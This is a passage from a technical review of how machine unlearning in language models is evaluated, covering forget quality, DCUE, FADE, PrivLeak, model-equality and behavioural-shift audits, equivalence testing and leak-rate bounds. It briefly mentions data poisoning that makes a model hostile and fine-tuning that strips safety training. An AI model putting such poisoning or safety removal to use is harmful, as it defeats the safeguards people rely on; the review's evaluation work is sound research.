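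Gradient ascent tends to ruin a language model if run for long, so developers stop it early. The researchers therefore tested whether the order of the training stages matters within a few steps. They took five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters and trained each in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe questions. They made four versions of each model, placing the refusal stage first, second, third or last and keeping the other three in the same order. As a test case, they then used three local methods to remove the refusal data.

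The position of the refusal stage made a large difference. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusal phrases by 14.9 when the refusals had come first, but by only 2.9 when they had come last. Recently learned material was usually the hardest to remove, and the version with refusals last showed the least forgetting in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The order also affected side effects. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the change in mathematics accuracy after gradient ascent differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst orders. Some versions gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning but still diverged afterwards, so checking the starting model's outputs would not have predicted the result.

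In a smaller experiment, training order also affected how far forgetting spread. Yu and colleagues taught a model two differently worded unsafe replies and one refusal for each of 40 prompts, using six different orders, and then removed one of the unsafe wordings. The other unsafe wording also became less likely than the refusal in two of the orders, but in the remaining four only the targeted wording did.

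These results are strong evidence that a local method cannot reliably match retraining if it does not account for how the model was trained. They are weaker evidence that retraining is an ill-posed target. The theorem assumes that both orders of the training stages share one retrained model, but the definition of (*ε*, *δ*)-unlearning fixes a training procedure, which naturally includes the order of the stages. Each order then has its own retrained model, which a developer can produce by repeating the stages in that order without the forget set.

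Part of the theorem still holds after this change. The distance between the two retrained models is fixed while the gap between the unlearned ones keeps growing, so eventually at least one unlearned model must miss its own target. But gradient ascent on a squared error has no natural stopping point, and would eventually move almost any model away from any target. The first few steps are what matter in practice, and the experiments do not settle that case because they never measure the distance to a retrained model.

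Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that use the retain set, methods that change the original training to make later deletion easier, and certified methods with stronger assumptions. Their result is that a method can have at most two of locality, independence from the training history, and equivalence to retraining. A developer who kept the training data and records can give up locality, but someone who downloaded a model without its history cannot even tell which retrained model to aim for.

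A similar problem can arise after training. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026) starts from one trained model and varies the order of deletion requests, citing earlier work in which that order affected the outcome. A model retrained once without any of the deleted data would be the same standard whatever the order.

### When nobody can afford to retrain

A developer who already had the retrained model would not need to unlearn anything. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes Distribution Correction-based Unlearning Evaluation (DCUE), a test that does not require a retrained model. It covers a common case in which a company takes an openly available model, trains it further on private data and later has to delete some of that data. The open model was not trained on the private data, so it can stand in for the retrained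 model. But it lacks what the retrained model would have learned from the retain set, and DCUE tries to correct for this.

In the test, a language model first picks out the words that decide each answer, such as "J.K. Rowling" in "The author of the Harry Potter series is J.K. Rowling". The researchers checked the first 200 selections by hand and found 97% correct. They then record the probabilities that the unlearned model and the open model give to these words, on both the forget set and a validation set of similar data that neither model has trained on.

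DCUE compares the two models' probabilities using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the shares of each model's probabilities that lie below it. The gap on the validation set estimates how much the retained data has changed the model's behaviour on material it has not seen. DCUE subtracts this estimate from the gap on the forget set. For example, if the gap is 0.30 on the forget set and 0.12 on the validation set, the corrected gap is 0.18. If the validation gap is larger, the corrected gap is zero. DCUE then uses a statistical test to convert the corrected gap into a p-value, and counts values near 1 as success.

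Miao and colleagues checked DCUE against a direct comparison with a retrained model, using 100 random validation sets. The p-values agreed closely, with one outlier in 200 trials on the small model Phi-1.5B and none on LLaMA2-7B. However, they tested only a model that had not been unlearned and the retrained model itself. Real unlearning methods produce models somewhere in between, and the check does not show how accurate DCUE's correction is for those models.

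DCUE can also understate the difference between the unlearned and retrained models. By the triangle inequality, subtracting one gap from the other gives only the smallest possible difference between them, assuming that the validation set correctly measures the effect of the retained data. If a method returned the model exactly to the open model's probabilities on the forget set, it would get a perfect DCUE score, even though a retrained model would probably have moved away from those probabilities.

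A large improvement in p-value can still leave a model's result far from the retrained model's. With 10% of the data to forget, LLaMA2-7B had a p-value of about 10⁻³³ before unlearning and 1.4 × 10⁻³⁰ after the best of six methods, a more than thousandfold increase, while the retrained model had a p-value of 1. The p-value also depends on how much data the test includes. A model that had not been unlearned had a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ when the forget set was 2% of the data and 3.9 × 10⁻⁵¹ when it was 20%, so p-values for forget sets of different sizes are not comparable.

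DCUE does not help with data from the original pretraining, because the open model has already seen it. Yoon and colleagues suggest instead using the last copy of the model saved before the data entered training, or retraining at a smaller scale. They ask researchers to state what the substitute does and does not approximate. An early copy lacks everything the model learned afterwards, and a small model may memorise less than a large one. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) avoids reference models by testing the statistical dependence among the model's own outputs for signs of the deleted data.

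Developers should also score the model as it was before unlearning, whichever reference they use. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) recommends this as a control, because a good score is little evidence that the method worked if the original model also scores well.

### Why refusal style and persona have no retrained model

A retrained model shows how a model would behave without certain data, but deleting data is unlikely to produce the politer refusals a developer might want. Removing every curt refusal from the training data could leave a model that refuses less often, and the developer would still have to specify how it should refuse. The same applies to an encouraging persona.

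A developer could train a new model from scratch with examples of the new style included and use it as the reference. But the result would depend on which examples they chose, and they would have to judge whether the model's refusals were good before using it as a standard. Retraining avoids this problem for data deletion only because the deletion request determines the training data.

A retrained model can serve as the standard when the goal is to undo an earlier change. If a model became hostile because somebody slipped poisoned examples into its training data, and the developer can identify them all, the natural reference is a model retrained without them. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments of this kind in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the poison's effects.

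For changes that add a behaviour, developers need substitutes for a retrained model. Outside the scope of the change, the original model is the obvious reference, but its faults become part of the standard. If the original gives a wrong drug dose and the changed model gives the right one, the correction counts as a side effect. Inside the scope, developers can compare the changed model with the original to see that something has changed, but the original has the style they want to replace.

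A prompted copy of the original model is more useful there. The developer instructs the copy, for example, to decline politely and suggest something lawful, and uses its replies as the standard for a changed model that receives no instruction. The copy provides a complete output distribution for every prompt without retraining. Forget-Aware Self-Distillation used such a copy as the teacher for its refusals.

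The prompted copy still has any knowledge it has been told to treat as unavailable, which Chen and colleagues had to filter out. It may also misinterpret the instruction, so two models can match perfectly and both be wrong, as when the two warm models endorsed antibiotics for a cold. A slightly different instruction would produce a different standard, even though the developer's intention is the same.

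The developer can check how much the wording matters by writing several versions of the instruction and comparing the resulting copies, much as Yong and colleagues compared their retrained models. If the copies differ from one another as much as from the unchanged original, matching one of them is poor evidence that the change has worked. If they agree closely, the wording matters less, but a person still has to read their replies and decide whether the model should behave this way.

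## How is closeness to a retrained model scored, and what do the scores miss?

Researchers usually score how closely an unlearned model matches a retrained one by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to selected answers. Comparing their replies word for word would not help, because the two models will word them differently. The score depends on which answers the researchers select and how they turn the comparison into a single number.

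### Forget quality

The best-known score of this kind is forget quality, which *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced together with a benchmark of fictitious authors. The benchmark has 200 authors, invented by GPT-4, with 20 questions each, as in *R-TOFU*. Because the authors don't exist, researchers know exactly what information about them was in a model's training data. They train a public model further on all 4,000 questions and answers, then use an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). The retrained model is the same public model further trained on only the remaining authors, which takes little compute because nobody has to repeat the pretraining.

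For each forgotten question, the researchers calculate a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) over five wrong answers ÷ P(right answer)^(1/length)

Length is the number of tokens, so each term is a typical probability per token. For a question about one author's genre, the right answer is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and a wrong one ends in "Romance". The right answer is paraphrased from the training data, because training may have inflated the probability of the exact wording. If a model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.8 per token and the wrong ones 0.4 on average, the ratio is 0.5. If it assigns them similar probabilities, the ratio is near 1. In an experiment in *Nullify* (2026), the ratios clustered near 0.57 before unlearning, and the retrained models' ratios centred on about 0.9.

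Each model now has one ratio per question. As in DCUE, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic *D* measures the gap between the two sets of ratios. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality, and 0.05 is the usual pass mark. Some papers report its base-10 logarithm, which makes a perfect score 0 and the pass mark about −1.3.

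### What follows from using a p-value as a score

As with DCUE, the p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the size of the gap. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation, where *n* is the number of forgotten questions:

forget quality ≈ 2 × exp(−*n* × *D*²)

If *D* is 0.2, the forget quality is about 0.40 with 40 questions, 0.0007 with 200 and 0.0000002 with 400. A model with this gap therefore passes easily when it has to forget 2 authors (40 questions) but fails badly when it has to forget 20 (400 questions).

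*TOFU* reports that a model that had not been through unlearning had a forget quality of 5 × 10⁻⁴ with 40 questions, 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 200 and 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ with 400. By the formula, these scores correspond to gaps of roughly 0.45, 0.41 and 0.33, so the worst score came from the smallest gap. Forget quality can therefore rank only methods tested on the same questions.

A high score may also just mean that the test had too few questions to detect a difference. Evidence that two models are close enough requires a test built around an equivalence margin.

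A low score does not prove that a model has retained anything. Maini and colleagues also scored the public model before it was trained on any data about the authors. It got 0.17 with 40 questions, 0.03 with 200 and 0.003 with 400, so it failed two of the three tests despite having no information about these people. This is probably because the retrained model had learned from data about the other authors what such biographies usually contain.

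### When the wording of the answer decides the score

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make a Llama model with 8 billion parameters forget two authors in its training data. Its forget quality, on a logarithmic scale, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. But when asked about one forgotten author's parents, the model still gave the exact training answer, that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The score had been computed on paraphrased answers, and when the researchers used the original answers instead, it fell to −31.05. Gradient ascent had changed the probabilities of the paraphrases enough to improve the score, but the original wording remained very likely.

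The scale of these figures is doubtful. The paper describes them as base-10 logarithms, but a test on two sets of 40 ratios cannot give a p-value below about 10⁻²³. The word-for-word answers are better evidence of the failure than the scores.

Conversely, the scores can fall even though the model still reveals the fact. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model what language another invented author writes in. The original answer was that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After training with NPO, the model answered "She mainly writes in English." The probability score of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the overlap with its wording from 1.00 to 0.20, but the new answer still named the language. Li and colleagues call the cause a squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible responses must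 add up to 1, so making one response less likely makes others more likely, and these are often rewordings of the same fact.

### Letting the models supply the answers

Cho and colleagues propose a score called FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence), which does not rely on answers that somebody wrote in advance. They draw 100 answers to each question from the retrained model and 100 from the unlearned one, and calculate how likely each model finds every answer:

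FADE = average of (log *p*ᵣ − log *p*ᵤ) over the retrained model's answers + average of (log *p*ᵤ − log *p*ᵣ) over the unlearned model's answers

Here *p*ᵣ is the probability under the retrained model and *p*ᵤ the probability under the unlearned one. FADE is zero if the two output distributions are identical. The first average is large when the unlearned model assigns low probability to the retrained model's answers, and the second is large when the unlearned model gives answers that the retrained model would rarely give. The researchers also calculate FADE between retrained models with different random seeds and treat the result as the lowest score a method could realistically reach.

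One question is about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. The table shows some of the most probable answers under retrained model A, with the negative log-likelihood of each under six models. A higher number means the answer is less probable under that model. DPO is a form of preference optimisation, used here to favour refusals over the forgotten answers.

| Her father is… | Retrained A | Retrained B | Retrained C | DPO | NPO | Gradient ascent |
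|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 25.1 | 1,856 |
| a respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 2,112 |
| a dietitian | 3.4 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 25.9 | 1,736 |
| an accountant | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 13.8 | 25.2 | 1,608 |

None of the retrained models was trained on text about the father, but they gave similar answers. Model A gives the videographer a probability of about 30%, while after DPO the probability is about one in 1.8 million. This answer therefore adds 14.4 − 1.2 = 13.2 to the first average for DPO, compared with 1.6 for retrained model B and 5.2 for C.

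None of the five methods that Cho and colleagues tested came close to the FADE scores between retrained models. DPO and NPO often levelled off far from those scores. Gradient ascent and gradient difference moved the model further from the retrained model as unlearning went on.

### How far FADE can be trusted

FADE counts a refusal as a large error if the retrained model would have guessed. After DPO, the model's most likely reply about the father was "My understanding doesn't cover that subject". This reply had a negative log-likelihood of 9.9 under the DPO model and 72.0 under the retrained model, a difference of 62.1. The DPO model's next most likely reply was that he is a civil engineer, where the difference was only 32.6. FADE therefore penalises an admission of ignorance more than an invented profession. That makes sense if guesses are accepted as the proper result of deletion, but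 FADE is the wrong score for a developer who has decided that the model should refuse.

Very unlikely answers can dominate a FADE score. A negative log-likelihood of 1,856 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁰⁶. Users would practically never see such an answer, or one with a probability of one in a billion, but the two can affect the score very differently. If two models' log-likelihoods differ by 5 on 99 sampled answers and by 1,855 on one more, the average difference is 23.5, and that one answer accounts for most of it. Long answers can also count for more, because the log-likelihood adds up over all their words. A FADE score close to the one retrained models get when compared with each other is good evidence that the models behave alike on the questions tested, but a score of 2,000 is not necessarily ten times as bad as one of 200. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which JensUn uses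 in training, has an upper limit and would avoid this problem.

FADE also needs a retrained model and the probabilities that both models give to any text, so an outside auditor who can only chat with a model cannot calculate it.

### Forgetting an artist's style

Image generators show the same conflict between scores. UnlearnCanvas is a benchmark in which a model that makes pictures from text has to forget an artistic style. Its main score, unlearn accuracy, is the percentage of pictures requested in the forgotten style that a separate classifier assigns to another style. Cho and colleagues trained several models without Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh as references. When they asked these models for a Van Gogh, the models consistently used another recognisable style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. The results for four unlearning methods were quite different:

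| Model | Unlearn accuracy for Van Gogh | FADE against a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 108.2 |
| Another retrained model | 99% | 1.9 |
| EDiff | 98% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
| SHS | 88% | 149.2 |
| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |

All four methods left the model further from the retrained one than the original was, including the two with almost perfect unlearn accuracy. EDiff and ESD produced pictures with no distinct style, which reveals the deletion as a fixed refusal does.

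The FADE values for images are less certain than those for text. Calculating the exact probability of an image takes too much computation, so the difference between the two models is estimated from how well each removes artificial noise. This method relies on the estimation error being similar for both models, which may not hold if unlearning has damaged one of them. But the difference is also visible in the images.

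### Why a broken model can score well

After gradient ascent, Li and colleagues asked a model what an invented author's parents did for a living, and it repeated the word "always". This reply scored 0.00 on three measures where zero means complete forgetting: the probability of the original answer, the overlap with its wording, and an inverted truth ratio. Like the leak count on which R²MU did well, these measures don't assess what replaces the original answer.

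Forget quality includes a comparison with a retrained model, but Maini and colleagues acknowledge that a model that produces nonsense can still score highly, because it may give the right answer and the wrong ones the same tiny probability. Their ratio is then close to 1, and the retrained model's ratios are often not far from 1 either. But a model with random parameters scored only 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when tested on 20 authors, about as badly as the model that had forgotten nothing, perhaps because its ratios were all nearly identical while the retrained model's varied.

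*TOFU* pairs forget quality with a second score, model utility, to catch broken models. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measurements of how well the model answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. A harmonic mean falls sharply if any one measurement is low. With eight measurements at 0.9 and one at 0.01, it is 0.08, whereas the ordinary average is 0.80.

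However, none of the nine measurements covers the forgotten authors. When Cho and colleagues used a method called IHL to remove 20 authors from a model, its forget quality was nearly perfect and its utility remained high, but its most likely answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father was the word "the", repeated. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with a classifier that checks answers about the forgotten authors for gibberish.

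A score can also penalise excessive forgetting directly. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark in which models have to forget the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles. Its six criteria are whether the model still recites the text, whether it still knows the facts, whether anyone can detect that it trained on the text, whether it keeps its other abilities, and how well the method handles large requests and repeated ones. The first two criteria treat less overlap with the forgotten material as better, so a model that only repeats one word would pass both.

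PrivLeak, the score for detection, includes a comparison with a retrained model. It relies on a membership inference attack called Min-K% Prob, which looks at the least likely words in a passage. If a model trained on the passage, even those words should be fairly likely. The attack tries to tell forgotten passages from similar ones that the model has never seen:

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

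Here, the AUC is the probability that a random forgotten passage looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. The retrained model's AUC is usually about 0.5. If the unlearned model's AUC is 0.1, PrivLeak is −80% and the model has forgotten too little. If it is 0.9, PrivLeak is +80% and the passages have become suspiciously unfamiliar. Only one of the eight methods tested in *MUSE* avoided severe leakage. On the news articles, *GROM* (2026) reports values above +100% for NPO and gradient difference, and −3.8% for its own method. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob can give quite different results depending on which passages are sampled, so a small difference in PrivLeak between two methods may be due to chance.

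### Matching outputs, different insides

A good forget quality does not guarantee that the forgotten material has left the parameters, and neither do matching outputs, as the experiment with Korean text showed. GUARD-IT, a method proposed by Turani and colleagues, steers the model's internal activations when a question resembles the forgotten material. Like REDaCT, it leaves the parameters unchanged. With two authors to forget, a small Llama model using GUARD-IT still reached a forget quality of 0.77, far above the pass mark.

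The gap can also exist when a method does change the parameters. Yong and colleagues prove that a classifier can give the same outputs as a retrained one while its internal representations differ. The final layer may use only part of the representation, so information about the forgotten pictures could remain in the rest without affecting the output.

In their experiments, SSD and a method called Amnesiac also reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and, like SCRUB, kept it above 97% on the others. The researchers also compared internal representations of the forgotten pictures with those of the retrained models. SSD scored 0.60, SCRUB 0.52 and Amnesiac 0.09, against 0.80 for the control. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.58, so SCRUB had made the representations less like those of a retrained model than they were before.

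Low similarity alone does not show that a model has kept the forgotten information. Amnesiac's 0.09 could mean only that the method scrambled the representations. A relearning test gives more direct evidence. When the researchers trained the unlearned models again on a few of the forgotten pictures, the models recovered the class faster than models that had never seen it. But all these experiments used image classifiers that had to forget a whole class, and the result may not hold for language models. Yong and colleagues offer their measure as a diagnostic, not as a standard that every deletion has to meet. The measure matters most when outsiders can obtain the model's parameters and train it further.

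### Testing the scores on related text

Many developers have no retrained model, so they use scores that need only the unlearned model and the forgotten text. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such scores hold up when someone tries to recover the text, for example with crafted prompts or a little further training. The most reliable was extraction strength, which reflects how much of an answer a user must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If the model needs the first two tokens of a ten-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.8. Extraction strength covers only the forgotten text, so a developer who wants to remove a whole subject also has to check whether the model can still produce related text.

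Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, therefore tested seven scores on new text derived from the forget set. They left out comparisons with a retrained model because retraining takes too much computation. In a preliminary experiment, they tried to make a Llama model forget a fantasy novel published after the model's pretraining, then applied Min-K% Prob to fan fiction based on the novel. Fan fiction sentences tended to appear less forgotten when their internal representations were further from those of the novel's sentences.

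For the main test, they generated related sentences automatically:

1. They trained a copy of the original model further on the forget set.
2. They generated sentences and repeatedly rephrased them, favouring words that this extra training had made more likely.
3. They pushed the sentences' internal representations away from those of the forget set.
4. They kept only fluent sentences that were far enough away and that the extra training had made clearly more likely.

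They compared scores on these related sentences with scores on the forget set, using three language models, two unlearning methods and three subjects (the novel, toxic comments and hazardous biology). They counted a score as inconsistent if the two averages differed by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 61.1% of the comparisons, and no score was consistent throughout. Inconsistency was most common for the novel, at about nine in ten comparisons, compared with about four in ten for the toxic comments. In most cases the related sentences looked less forgotten than the forget set. But on one score, which compares a sentence's likelihood with how well it compresses, the related biology sentences looked more forgotten than the forget set in all six combinations of model and method.

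Jia and colleagues deliberately looked for difficult sentences, so the 61.1% does not estimate how often these scores would fail on ordinary text. When they required less distance from the forget set, the differences shrank, some of them almost to zero. The unlearning methods may also be part of the problem, since a score that shows more remaining knowledge on related text could be correct. In that case, the mistake would be concluding from the forget set alone that the whole subject is gone. The result is a serious problem for a developer who wants to remove a subject, but not necessarily for one who only has to delete the novel's text.

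## How can samples show that two models behave the same or differently?

An outside auditor who can only chat with a model cannot calculate FADE or forget quality, but can collect many replies and compare them statistically. Showing that behaviour changed inside the scope takes a different kind of test from showing that it stayed much the same elsewhere.

### Testing for any difference

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for customers who pay a company for access to a language model. Without telling them, the company might compress the model to save money, train it further or substitute another one. The customer samples responses from the company's model and from a trusted copy of the original, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same output distribution.

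The test needs a measure of similarity between two responses, which statisticians call a kernel. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. From these counts they calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between models P and Q:

MMD = average similarity of two responses from P + average similarity of two responses from Q − 2 × average similarity of a response from P and one from Q

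Suppose two responses from P match at 12 positions on average, two from Q match at 14, and one from P and one from Q match at 10. The MMD is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If the models were identical, all three averages would be equal apart from chance, and the MMD would be close to zero.

The customer can use a permutation test to check whether an MMD of 6 is larger than chance would produce. They pool both models' responses to each prompt, split them randomly into two new groups and recalculate the MMD, repeating this 1,000 times. If the models are the same, the real grouping is equivalent to a random one. If only 12 of the 1,000 random groupings give an MMD of 6 or more, the p-value is about 0.012. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues instead drew many pairs of samples from the original model to see how much the MMD varies by chance. Permutation tests gave the same trends.

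The kernel determines which differences the test can find. A kernel that counts only identical responses would detect any difference with enough samples, but a small sample of long responses contains hardly any duplicates. A kernel that records only whether each response passed some check ignores everything else about the response. Matching by position is a compromise that works well with small samples but cannot detect some differences.

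Gao and colleagues tested the method with 25 prompts, each a 100-character string from Wikipedia in one of five languages. Each model continued the text for up to 50 tokens, giving an average of 10 responses per prompt and 250 in total. The researchers measured the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. Median power was 77.4% against models that they had watermarked (adjusting word choice to leave a detectable pattern) or quantised (storing the parameters with less numerical precision). Power was much lower against the mildest quantisation, to 16 bits. When they substituted a different model, the test always detected it, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where power was about 75%.

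The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or computer code. After one pass through the data, or 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, including on Wikipedia prompts when the training data was code. Most trained changes will probably cause detectable differences outside their intended scope, so a developer who requires no difference at all there will reject nearly all of them.

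### Testing for a difference larger than a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, allow for small changes. Their test looks at one behaviour, which a scoring function rates from 0 to 1 for each response, and asks whether the two models' scores differ by more than a chosen tolerance. It treats the evidence as the winnings of a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money:

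1. Both models respond to a new prompt, and the scoring function rates the two responses.
2. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, converts each rating into a number between −½ and ½. It tries to give the original model's responses the higher numbers.
3. The gambler's money is multiplied by (1 + the original's number − the changed model's number) / e^tolerance.
4. If the money reaches 20, the test stops and reports a change. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores and the process repeats.

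If the true difference is within the tolerance, the numerator averages at most 1 + tolerance. That is never more than e^tolerance, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times its starting amount to at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt, whereas repeatedly recalculating an ordinary p-value would raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. If the models do differ and the money grows by a steady 3% per prompt, it reaches 20 times its starting amount in about 100 prompts.

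Richter and colleagues first set the tolerance to zero and looked for changes in toxicity. They removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning, saving ten copies of each. For Llama 3, the test used up to 2,000 responses and detected a difference almost 80% of the time, even for the copies closest to the original. When both sets of responses came from the same model, it wrongly reported a difference less than 5% of the time.

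They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks that were not meant to affect toxicity. All five versions became more toxic, and one became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. The researchers set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance between the original model and the same model with different sampling settings. At that level, the test detected all five versions every time. As they raised the tolerance towards a version's actual distance from the original, the test detected that version less often.

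In a translation study, researchers set the tolerance to the amount of change caused by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. They compared Llama 3 with Aya-23, a model built for many languages, and the test nearly always detected a difference after 100 samples. Aya-23's translations were much better, with an average score of 0.297 for overlap with reference translations, compared with 0.168 for Llama 3. A positive result therefore means that behaviour has changed, but the developer has to look at the scores to see whether it got worse.

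Both tolerances came from changes that the developer already considers harmless. This is a sensible way to choose a tolerance, because a distance of 0.0038 means little by itself.

Most later work has made detection cheaper. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one response per prompt from the company's model, which it ranks among many responses from a local copy of the original. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detected a single step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but the company must reveal the log probability of one output token. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) need only the output tokens. They use prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the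 most probable, so that a slight change in the model changes which one it favours. This cuts costs by a factor of 30. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to an agent's choice of tools instead of the wording of its replies.

The methods that need the fewest resources are good at detecting that a model has changed, but they reveal little about what has changed. A different token where two were almost equally likely proves that the model has changed, but its advice about antibiotics might still be just as good.

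### Why finding no difference does not show sameness

In one experiment, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applied a sequential test to a suspect model whose responses differed only slightly from the original's. The test detected the difference in about 1% of 2,000 runs. The paper treats the other runs as indeterminate because the test had too little evidence to decide. Richter and colleagues' test has the same limitation. If the gambler never reaches 20, the difference may be within the tolerance, or the auditor may have stopped too early.

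A standard significance test assumes that two models don't differ unless the data show otherwise. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) instead assumes that they differ by at least an equivalence margin, which the developer fixes in advance. One test must rule out that the changed model's rate is higher by the margin or more, and the other that it is lower by that much. If each test uses the usual 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because it leaves 5% on each side.

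Suppose a developer makes a model's refusals more polite and wants to know whether it still refuses equally often. They decide in advance that a difference of less than 3 percentage points does not matter. The original refuses 20% of a broad set of requests and the changed model 21%. What they can conclude depends on how many independent responses they collected:

| Responses per model | 95% interval for the difference | 90% interval for the difference | Shows a difference? | Shows equivalence within 3 points? |
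|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.5 to 4.5 | −2.0 to 4.0 | No | No |
| 5,000 | −0.6 to 2.6 | −0.3 to 2.3 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Yes | Yes |

With 1,000 responses, the developer has learned very little, because the 90% interval extends almost 3 points on either side of the estimate. The two refusal rates would have had to be practically identical for the test to show equivalence. With 5,000, the developer can say that any change is smaller than 3 points. With 20,000, the developer can show that the models differ, but by less than the developer cares about.

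Published claims often lack this evidence. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Amogh Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims from research papers, model descriptions and company documentation that a compressed model performs as well as its original. None stated a margin in advance. The paper also reanalysed 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original, using a margin of 2 points. Among 1,398 comparisons from an older public leaderboard, 4.9% showed equivalence, 26.5% showed a difference and 69% showed neither. Among 309 newer comparisons from a single company, 78% showed neither. Many of the compressed models may be as good as their developers believed, but the evaluations were too small to show it.

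The number of test questions can be worked out beforehand. When both models answer the same questions and each answer is right or wrong, Singh calculates it as:

number of questions = (2.49 × √(disagreement rate) / margin)²

The disagreement rate is the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right. For MMLU it was typically 0.14, so a margin of 2 points (0.02) requires 2,164 questions. Halving the margin quadruples this to 8,656. The formula is meant to give an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the models are truly equal, but the actual chance is about 60%, because the estimated difference can be either too high or too low to pass. Changing the formula's constant from 2.49 to 2.93 corrects this and raises the requirement for a 2-point margin to about 3,000 questions. The test needs even more questions if the models truly differ a little.

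Whether two models count as equivalent can depend on the margin, the largest difference the test allows. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) asked 47 people to rate ten models' answers against expert references. All 28 pairs among the eight models with similar scores were equivalent within 5 points, but only 24 were equivalent within 3. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points. By that standard, all 12 models tested counted as equally good in both languages, although four showed a statistically significant gap of up to 4.8 points.

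Developers should fix the equivalence margin before they see the data, because otherwise they could always choose one just wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins afterwards but describes them only as exclusion bounds. Such a bound rules out differences above a certain size but doesn't imply that smaller ones are harmless.

### How often could a rare response occur?

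A margin of 3 points may be acceptable for refusals of harmless requests, but it is far too wide for a model that must not reveal a patient's diagnosis. In that case, the developer needs an upper limit on how often the model reveals it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* calculates this limit from sampled responses with the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to put a confidence limit on a proportion. If none of *n* independent responses leaks the information, the limit at 95% confidence is:

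highest plausible leak rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of *n* sampled responses leaks the information, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the leak rate is roughly 3/*n*. With no leaks in 300 responses, the rate could still be about 1%, which would mean around 1,000 leaks if users asked the question 100,000 times. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses without a leak. If 3 of the 300 responses leak the information, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

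Some leaks are partial, for instance when a model recites half of a deleted paragraph. For these, the paper scores each response from 0 to 1 and bounds the probability that the next response scores above a threshold *x*:

highest plausible probability = share of samples scoring above *x* + √(ln(1/*α*) / 2*n*)

Here *α* is 0.05 for 95% confidence. This bound holds for every threshold at once, but it is much looser for rare events. If none of 300 samples scores above the threshold, the upper limit is 7%. A developer who chooses a single threshold beforehand can count each response as a leak or not, which lowers the limit to 1%.

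Sampling has contradicted conclusions that researchers drew from greedy decoding. The same paper tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten the answers, but sampled responses still contained some of them, and for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10%. In an experiment on one question about an invented author, some unlearning methods had identical scores under greedy decoding but quite different distributions of leakage over 1,024 samples.

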